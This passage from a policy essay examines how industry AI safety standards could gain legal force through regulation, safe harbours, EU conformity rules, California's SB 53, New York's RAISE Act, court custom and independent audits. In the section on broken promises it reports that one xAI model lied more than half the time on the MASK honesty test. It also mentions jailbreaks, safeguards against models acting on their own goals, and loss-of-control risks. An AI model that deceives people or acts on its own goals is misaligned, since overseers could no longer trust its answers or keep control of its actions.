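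Nguyen and colleagues would split the money by function. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems practical, because a small group can write a specification for far less than it costs to run large models through thousands of tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another intermediary, which would accredit and fund evaluators. Steele's Roosevelt Institute essay, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), draws the stricter lesson from finance that self-regulators can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight.

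Nguyen and colleagues observe that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI body would regularly produce such information, and its early access to models from every leading developer would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Hassabis proposed running the sensitive tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories, whose staff already handle secrets. That risks turning the body into a branch of the intelligence services that hides its criteria as well as its findings. To guard against this, the body could publish the topics an assessment covers and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, so that developers could prepare without training their models on the answers. SAFA could do the same only if the government agreed to share its secret tests, which is harder to arrange because the companies decided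 to go ahead alone.

Legitimacy is a problem abroad as well as at home. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Frazier argues that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one the US government runs alone. Both can be right, because Frazier is comparing the private body with a US agency, not an international one. Frazier's comparison looks stronger after June, when Washington cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 with a single letter. But foreign governments don't have to choose between two American institutions. Stan noted that two days before the SAFA report, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

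Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public at home would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared, and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Supporters can reasonably say that no technical body should try to settle all of these issues. An organisation that tests whether AI can help people make biological weapons has no special knowledge of unemployment, and will do its main job better if it sticks to that job. This reply fails if the companies cite SAFA's approval as proof that their products are good for society in general.

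FINRA's examiners can demand records from any member, while outside evaluators of AI models usually see only what a company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. SAFA could improve on this quickly if its members signed contracts guaranteeing access to every frontier model. Signing would be a good early test of whether the companies were willing to submit to oversight. Ideally, the contracts would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which Hassabis's review before release would miss. Industry money would also let a private body compete for researchers whom a government agency could not afford. But some of these researchers would come from the companies they would be judging, and might hope to return.

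Supporters have their weakest answer on measurement, because no institutional design can make up for poor tests. Nguyen and colleagues point out that benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them, that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the system. Hassabis proposed updating the evaluations about every quarter, retiring old benchmarks and eventually building secret tests without the labs' help.

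That would keep the tests relevant but make them less stable. A developer that spent nine months on a model could see the tests change three times before the model was ready. FINRA avoids such surprises by filing its rule changes publicly, but its pace would be too slow for AI. A compromise would be to publish each new threshold a few months before it took effect, with exceptions only for newly discovered dangers. Under the SAFA plan, a body set up by the developers themselves would decide which dangers were serious enough to change the rules without notice.

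## How a private standard enters law

Developers and the Commerce Secretary could legally ignore even an excellent testing standard from SAFA. Regulators, legislators and judges can give a private standard legal force. A regulator can write it into a regulation. A legislature can protect companies from lawsuits if they follow the standard, presume that those companies comply with a broader law, or require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Judges can use the standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. All of these methods affect companies, but only some restrict what officials may do.

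### Incorporation by reference

A regulator incorporates a standard by reference when it names the document in a regulation and orders companies to follow it, without reprinting the text. Congress encouraged this in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would conflict with other law or be impractical. An agency that prefers its own standard must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation.

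Under OMB's Circular A-119, revised in 2016, a voluntary consensus body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, hear appeals and work by consensus. A body controlled by three developers would fail the balance requirement. Agencies may still use standards from such a body, but the Act gives them no reason to prefer those standards. SAFA's membership rules will therefore affect how easily an agency could adopt its work.

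The Act doesn't expand what agencies can regulate. No federal statute gives an agency general power over the safety of frontier models, so for now no agency can incorporate an AI safety standard for that purpose. An agency that had the power could adopt only part of a standard. The circular leaves agencies free to decide how much protection the public needs, so a regulator could adopt the CJS scale but set its own level at which a developer must withdraw a model.

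To write a private standard into law, an agency has to name the exact edition, show that the people affected can reasonably get a copy, publish the proposed rule, and consider comments before issuing it. The White House's August framework would fail the second requirement because it is unpublished.

Once a regulation adopts a private standard, companies must follow it or face the penalties in the underlying statute. The standard also binds the agency, so companies know what they have to meet. Under *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, a 1954 Supreme Court decision, agencies must follow their own regulations until they formally change them. An agency therefore can't punish a company under the regulation for failing a test that the regulation doesn't contain.

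Incorporated standards also go out of date, because a new edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. Federal workplace safety rules still cite some standards from the 1960s. Hassabis wanted to update frontier tests about every quarter, but many agencies need longer than that just to deal with comments. Congress avoided this problem for cribs and other baby products. When the private standards body revises a standard, the new edition becomes law after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission decides that it doesn't improve safety. A similar rule for AI, with a shorter wait, would be worth trying. The agency's right to refuse a revision would also help answer nondelegation objections like the one Alpine raised against FINRA.

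Incorporation would help developers less in export control, the area of law behind the June letter. Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export rules from the usual requirement to take public comments and from most court review. If Commerce wrote an industry test into those rules, developers would know the criterion, but the department could replace it at any time.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it followed a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, offers one to businesses that maintain and follow a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a framework on the state's list, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. If hackers steal personal data and the victims sue, alleging that poor security caused the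 breach, the business can use its programme as an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the business proves that it conformed.

When a standards body revises a listed framework, businesses have a year to comply with the new version, so Ohio avoids the problem federal regulators have with outdated editions. But the safe harbour is a defence only against tort claims, meaning claims for wrongful harm, so a customer can still sue for breach of contract. The Federal Trade Commission can also bring its own case, because the safe harbour binds Ohio's courts but not federal officials.

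Legislators could copy this for frontier AI without creating a new regulator. They would need to name a precise standard, because a safe harbour for "industry best practice" would still leave room to dispute what best practice was. They would also have to accept that if the standard was too weak, victims would bear the loss. A sensible compromise would be to protect companies only from ordinary negligence claims, and only while a public authority kept the standard on its list.

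A legislature can remove a safe harbour before it takes effect, as Colorado's did. The state's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies whose AI systems helped to make decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. A company would have had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing or feedback and otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which regulates automated tools that materially influence such decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

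ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. The defence in the old Act is also gone. Companies must instead give notice before using a covered tool, provide information within 30 days of an adverse outcome, keep records for three years and, in some circumstances, offer human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The National Law Review reports that companies get 60 days to correct a violation if they meet certain conditions. This gives them notice and a chance to respond, but the law does not reward them for following a standard.

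The starting date of Colorado's new law, 1 January 2027, is uncertain because xAI has sued. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement of both the old and the new law until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and that this ruling has to wait for the state's detailed rules. A company that obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification to prepare for the original Act may have improved its management, but it lost the legal benefit before it could use it. Texas still offers a similar defence, based on NIST's framework, under an AI law that took effect in January 2026.

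### Presumption of conformity

European product laws often state a goal and leave the technical detail to private standards. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards that specify what this requires. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the standard becomes a harmonised standard.

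A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. The company may use another method, but then it must show that the product complies. The presumption is valuable to a small company, which can follow a checklist instead of arguing with regulators in several countries about what "appropriate" accuracy means.

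A national authority can order a company to fix or withdraw a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must normally give its reasons and allow the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can act faster in an emergency. These rules would have given Anthropic a much better procedure than it got in June, unless officials had called the jailbreak urgent.

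Companies have not yet been able to use the presumption because the standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures, which the standards bodies adopted in October 2025, to deliver them by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it meant fewer people took part in the drafting. Several standards are now expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, and the Commission is drafting interim guidance in case of further delays.

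The delay to the standards also delayed the law. Companies were due to meet the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, notes that without the standards they could not be sure how to demonstrate compliance. Niestadt's briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also mentions delays in choosing the national authorities. On 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules*. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption, so legislators could have avoided depending on the standards bodies, but they chose to wait.

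Even when the standards arrive, they will do little for frontier developers, because they cover high-risk uses, not whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but none exists, and developers rely on the EU's code of practice in the meantime.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish, implement and comply with their own safety frameworks. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (AGORA database of AI laws,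 *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

This clause requires a company to explain what it does about standards, but not to adopt one. The Act doesn't define industry consensus or assign anyone to decide when it exists. A developer could write that it had read the Frontier Model Forum's guidance and rejected all of it, and could fairly argue that it had complied.

Once a company writes a standard into its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all put the same SAFA standard in their frameworks, the state could enforce it against all three without a new statute. But any of them could drop the standard on its own, and would only have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days of doing so.

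SB 53 lets a company comply by meeting an outside standard in only one area, incident reporting. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own reporting rules. A developer can then choose to meet the federal standard instead of the state's rules, but it breaks California law if it fails to do so. A private reporting standard could therefore enter California law through federal guidance, but not directly.

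New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a tougher version, under which developers would have had to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 almost clause by clause, with a few differences that matter:

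| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs |
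| Further rules | Narrow power, over federal substitutes for incident reporting | Broad power to implement the act and add reporting duties |

The words "in detail" give New York a stronger argument against a company that covers industry standards in one vague sentence. The state's rulemaking power could matter more. For example, its new office within the Department of Financial Services could require developers to report which edition of a testing standard they used and where they departed from it. An order to adopt the standard would be easier to challenge than a reporting requirement, because the act requires companies to have a framework but sets no minimum level of safety. The state seems to be taking enforcement seriously. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

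Both acts are partial evidence that officials can adopt what developers agree on. In each, the legislature recorded that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", then made them compulsory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as "a complex coevolution between governments and companies". Legislators adopted the form of framework that the companies shared but let each company set its own thresholds.

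Industry opposition also helped keep the laws light. To address opponents' concerns, California's legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the $100 million revenue threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York cut its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits.

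### Two different frameworks under one law

Suppose one company promises in its framework to have outsiders test every major release for two weeks beforehand, and a rival promises only internal testing. Both then release equally dangerous models without any outside testing. Only the first company has broken the law, and it could owe $1 million. The law treats the two companies alike only in requiring each to keep its own promises.

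If a company can be sued for breaking its own safety policy, its lawyers have a reason to promise less. Customers and journalists also read these policies, which gives companies some reason to promise more, but a vague promise is safer in court. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve companies' policies covered how often to evaluate a model. An attorney general could hardly sue the other three for testing too rarely if the frameworks the law requires of them also left this out.

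The largest developers now also separate their voluntary commitments from their legal ones. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains separate and voluntary, as TensorFeed notes. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its older *Preparedness Framework* still contains internal practices that go beyond the legal requirements. A state would find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary documents, although SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

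OpenAI's legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, according to AESOP Academy (2026). OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* a year earlier. The subject probably returned because the European code lists manipulation among the main risks. A common external list can evidently make frameworks more alike, even when each company writes its own.

SB 53 lets any company assessing catastrophic risk disregard information that the public can already get, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic argued in June that rival models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. That argument wouldn't qualify a company for the exception, because the rivals are foundation models too.

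California could still make frameworks easier to compare. According to Ziosi, how much detail they should contain is one of the choices the state has to make early in implementing the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants any federal law to go further by letting agencies start formal standard-setting, draw on the companies' own commitments and hold every company to the resulting standards. But a draft federal bill closely follows the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and might override them. Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state law without a rigorous federal regime, and that even with one it should preserve people's ordinary right to sue.

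### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Courts can hold a company to a standard that no legislature has adopted. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry custom is evidence of what reasonable care involves. A developer that skipped a test all its rivals ran would look careless, even if it had never agreed to run the test. Running the test would help the developer's defense, though it could still lose the case.

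The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 1932. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia when they ran into a gale. Two barges sank with their cargo. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working receiver. Their owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply radios.

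Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices. A suitable radio was cheap, and a tug with several barges in tow could not easily escape bad weather once it had arrived. A court could therefore find an industry's habits persuasive, but was not bound by them.

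Hand later put the underlying idea as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose an extra 100 hours of red-teaming would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of a $40 million loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is $400,000, so a developer that skipped the work would be negligent under the formula, even if the whole industry skipped it.

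Standards bodies have a legal reason not to settle for the least demanding standard their members will accept. If developers knew of a cheap and effective safeguard and left it out of their common standard, a victim's lawyer would cite the standard as proof that the whole industry had lagged on safety. But judges are unlikely to overrule a serious, recent standard lightly, because they rarely know enough about AI to improve on it.

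### When a developer follows the standard and harm still occurs

Suppose an agreed standard requires 400 hours of expert attacks on a model's cyber safeguards and allows release if nobody finds a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher. A large developer follows the standard exactly, keeps good records and passes. Four months later, criminals discover a jailbreak nobody foresaw and use the model to write ransomware. The ransomware shuts down a hospital chain for six days, costs it $40 million and injures several patients by delaying their treatment.

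| Route | Penalty for the developer | Lawsuits by victims | Official restrictions on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation in a future federal rule | None under the rule | Usually continue; compliance counts in the developer's favour | Need an amended rule or another legal power |
| Ohio's safe harbour, extended to AI harms | No effect on regulators | Negligence claims fail if the developer proves conformity | No effect |
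| Colorado's current law | Doesn't apply: it covers decisions about consumers | No protection | No effect |
| EU presumption, if a standard for general-purpose models existed | Unlikely unless the Commission rebuts the presumption | Continue | Possible for serious risks, normally after a hearing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None if the framework promised only this standard | Continue | No power to withdraw a model for being dangerous |
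| Industry custom | None | The court decides whether 400 hours was enough | No effect |

In California, the developer could owe up to $1 million despite having met the industry standard if its own framework had promised 500 hours. But it would probably not have to report the attack to the state, because SB 53 generally counts harm from misuse as a critical safety incident only if it comes from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, a gap that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered a mistake.

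Patients in Europe would have a stronger claim than the presumption suggests, because a new EU directive lets them sue the developer of defective software without proving that the developer was careless. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Following a voluntary standard would help the developer argue that its model wasn't defective, but would not be a complete defence.

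None of the American routes would prevent another letter like the one of 12 June unless Congress said explicitly that a federal safety rule limits the government's export powers.

### Which routes give the most predictability

Ranked by how well they would work once fully in place, the routes come out in this order:

1. Incorporation by reference. Every company faces the same published test, and the agency has to follow it too. Its weakness is slow updating, which Congress could reduce with a procedure like the one for baby products.
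2. Presumption of conformity. Companies get known criteria and usually a hearing, but authorities can rebut the presumption or act against a product that complies. It could be the better choice where technology changes quickly, because a company may depart from an outdated standard if it can justify another method.
3. Safe harbours. A company can predict the outcome of one kind of lawsuit fairly well, but the protection doesn't extend to federal regulators.
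4. Laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A company knows which promises it must keep, and the state can punish only a short list of failures. But the criteria differ from company to company, and each company can change its own.
5. Industry custom. A company learns whether it did enough only after the harm, from a court that may decide that its whole industry did too little.

As of December 2026, frontier developers have no safety standard incorporated into federal law, no harmonised European standard and no safe harbour designed for catastrophic risks. The available routes are SB 53, the courts and, soon, the RAISE Act. Putting the same precise test in several companies' frameworks is therefore the quickest way to give an industry standard legal force, and California's attorney general could enforce the test as soon as the companies published it.

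## Checking that companies do what they agreed

California's attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but must first find out that it did. Most of the relevant facts are inside the company, such as who attacked the model in tests before release, for how long, and what managers did with the results. So far, outsiders have had to judge mainly from what companies choose to publish.

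### The public record

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House pledges, including Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the pledges' own words. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and gave the same answer in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76%. They put much of the disagreement down to the wording of the pledges, which leaves unclear, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

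The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership may have helped, but these companies also have the most to publish about frontier models, and all six signed in the first round.

Results varied even more by pledge. Companies scored highest on watermarking, at 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and mostly passed by default. The other half averaged 84%. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven companies getting zero. The paper gives the average for this pledge as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

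A point means that a company published a suitable claim, which may not be true. If a company scored zero for weight security, its model may still be hard to steal. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had missed at least one part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR later counted twelve frameworks, none of them from Mistral AI or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and both companies still lacked a full framework in mid-2026.

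*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

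These scores cover what companies wrote, not what they did or whether their plans would work. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The index also covers matters such as military use and performance on safety benchmarks, so a grade doesn't measure compliance with any one pledge. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

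| Company | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

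Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact grades. But three teams using different methods all ranked Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two, so that part of the ranking is probably sound, at least as a ranking of what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges it had to assume the companies' official reports were truthful.

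### Broken, disputed and rewritten promises

xAI's case is the simplest. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, reports xAI's explanation that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The framework should have said so if that was the intention.

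OpenAI's case depends on how its safety framework is interpreted. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own goals, and that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not meeting the required standard, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguard is poor because it depends on a condition that the company can't reliably test.

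At Google, the dispute was over which model an updated "Deep Think" mode ran on. The mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to a new evaluation after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on it. An auditor with access to Google's deployment records could probably settle this quickly.

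Other companies have changed their promises openly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, explained why the company dropped its promise to pause. He said that crossing a threshold would have forced a very costly slowdown while competitors kept going, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

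Google DeepMind gave less explanation for the changes in the third version of its framework than Anthropic, which had argued for its own changes at length. DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", removed a numerical example of how much faster AI research would have to become to count as dangerous, and allowed itself to take competitors' risks into account when deciding on a release. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause.

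Karnofsky's account is good evidence for common standards, because a rule is less of a burden on each leading developer when it binds them all. It also supports outside checking, because employees who decide whether their own company's model has crossed a threshold know how much a "yes" would hurt the company.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Suppose a developer promises that outside experts will spend 400 hours attacking each major model before release, and that a safety officer can stop the release. An evaluator can test the model to find out whether its safeguards still fail, but someone has to audit the company to learn whether the experts worked the 400 hours or anyone overruled the safety officer.

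*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The paper recommends that auditors look at the whole organisation, partly because a model can cause harm before its developer sells it, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while employees are using it. But an audit can't replace model tests, since a company might follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

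In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) that let government researchers test their models directly. Wang and colleagues accepted these memoranda as evidence of information sharing with government. The arrangement avoids one conflict of interest, because the developer doesn't choose or pay a private assessor. But a developer can withdraw, and access to a model doesn't give CAISI the right to read the company's internal emails or question its safety officer.

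### How an audit works

An audit of the 400-hour promise would go through six steps:

1. Scope. The auditor and the developer settle which claims, models and dates the audit covers. Here it might be every major release in the past year, including models that only employees use.
2. Access. The developer hands over the testers' contracts, logs and reports, and the record of each release decision. The auditor might have to read the most sensitive papers on the premises, without copying them.
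3. Evidence. The auditor compares the hours in the contracts with the logs, checks that the version the experts attacked was the one the developer released, repeats some of the attacks, and interviews the safety officer in private.
4. Finding. The auditor might conclude that three releases met the promise and that a fourth got only 310 hours. The developer can correct factual errors but can't rewrite the conclusion.
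5. Publication. The public gets a summary or a redacted report. The company's board gets the full text, and in some cases a regulator does too.
6. Remedy. The developer fixes the problem and the auditor comes back to check. If the promise was legally binding, the state can also seek a penalty.

A review's finding can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one no longer holds. They would schedule occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, and add extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Automated monitoring would run in between.

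### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois was the first state to require such audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

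The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois will accept a federal reporting regime in place of its own only if the federal regime requires comparable audits.

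These access rules are strong, but officials may not see everything the auditor found. The developer decides which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and sends the state the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it. Legislators could add this right in one sentence, and its omission is odd because the act already exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom of information requests.

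The auditor must also recommend improvements where the developer fell short, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt them. The state's main leverage is the penalty for breaking the law, which is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a repeat.

A bigger problem is that Illinois, like California and New York, largely lets each developer decide what goes in its framework. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its legally binding framework would probably pass it, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. Gallagher may be too harsh about the motive, but an audit can only hold a developer to what its framework promises. A common standard would help by giving auditors the same test for every developer.

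### Levels of assurance

Two audits can both end in a pass and deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference visible:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends it as the starting point for all frontier AI.
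- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. It is also not yet feasible.

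Illinois's access rules look broad enough to allow an audit close to AAL-2, but the act doesn't specify a level. One auditor could satisfy a lenient reading of the law by only checking documents, while another could also interview staff and repeat tests. Legislators or a standards body could prevent this by setting a minimum level, which would also let officials compare reports from different auditors.

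### When the audited company pays

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the best-known warning about letting audited companies pay their auditors. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. Bad models and a falling housing market were partly to blame, so the downgrades don't prove that the fees corrupted the ratings.

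Better evidence comes from the early 1970s, when Moody's charged bond issuers but its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

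Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the next year. There are so few frontier developers that losing one as a client could badly hurt a small audit firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

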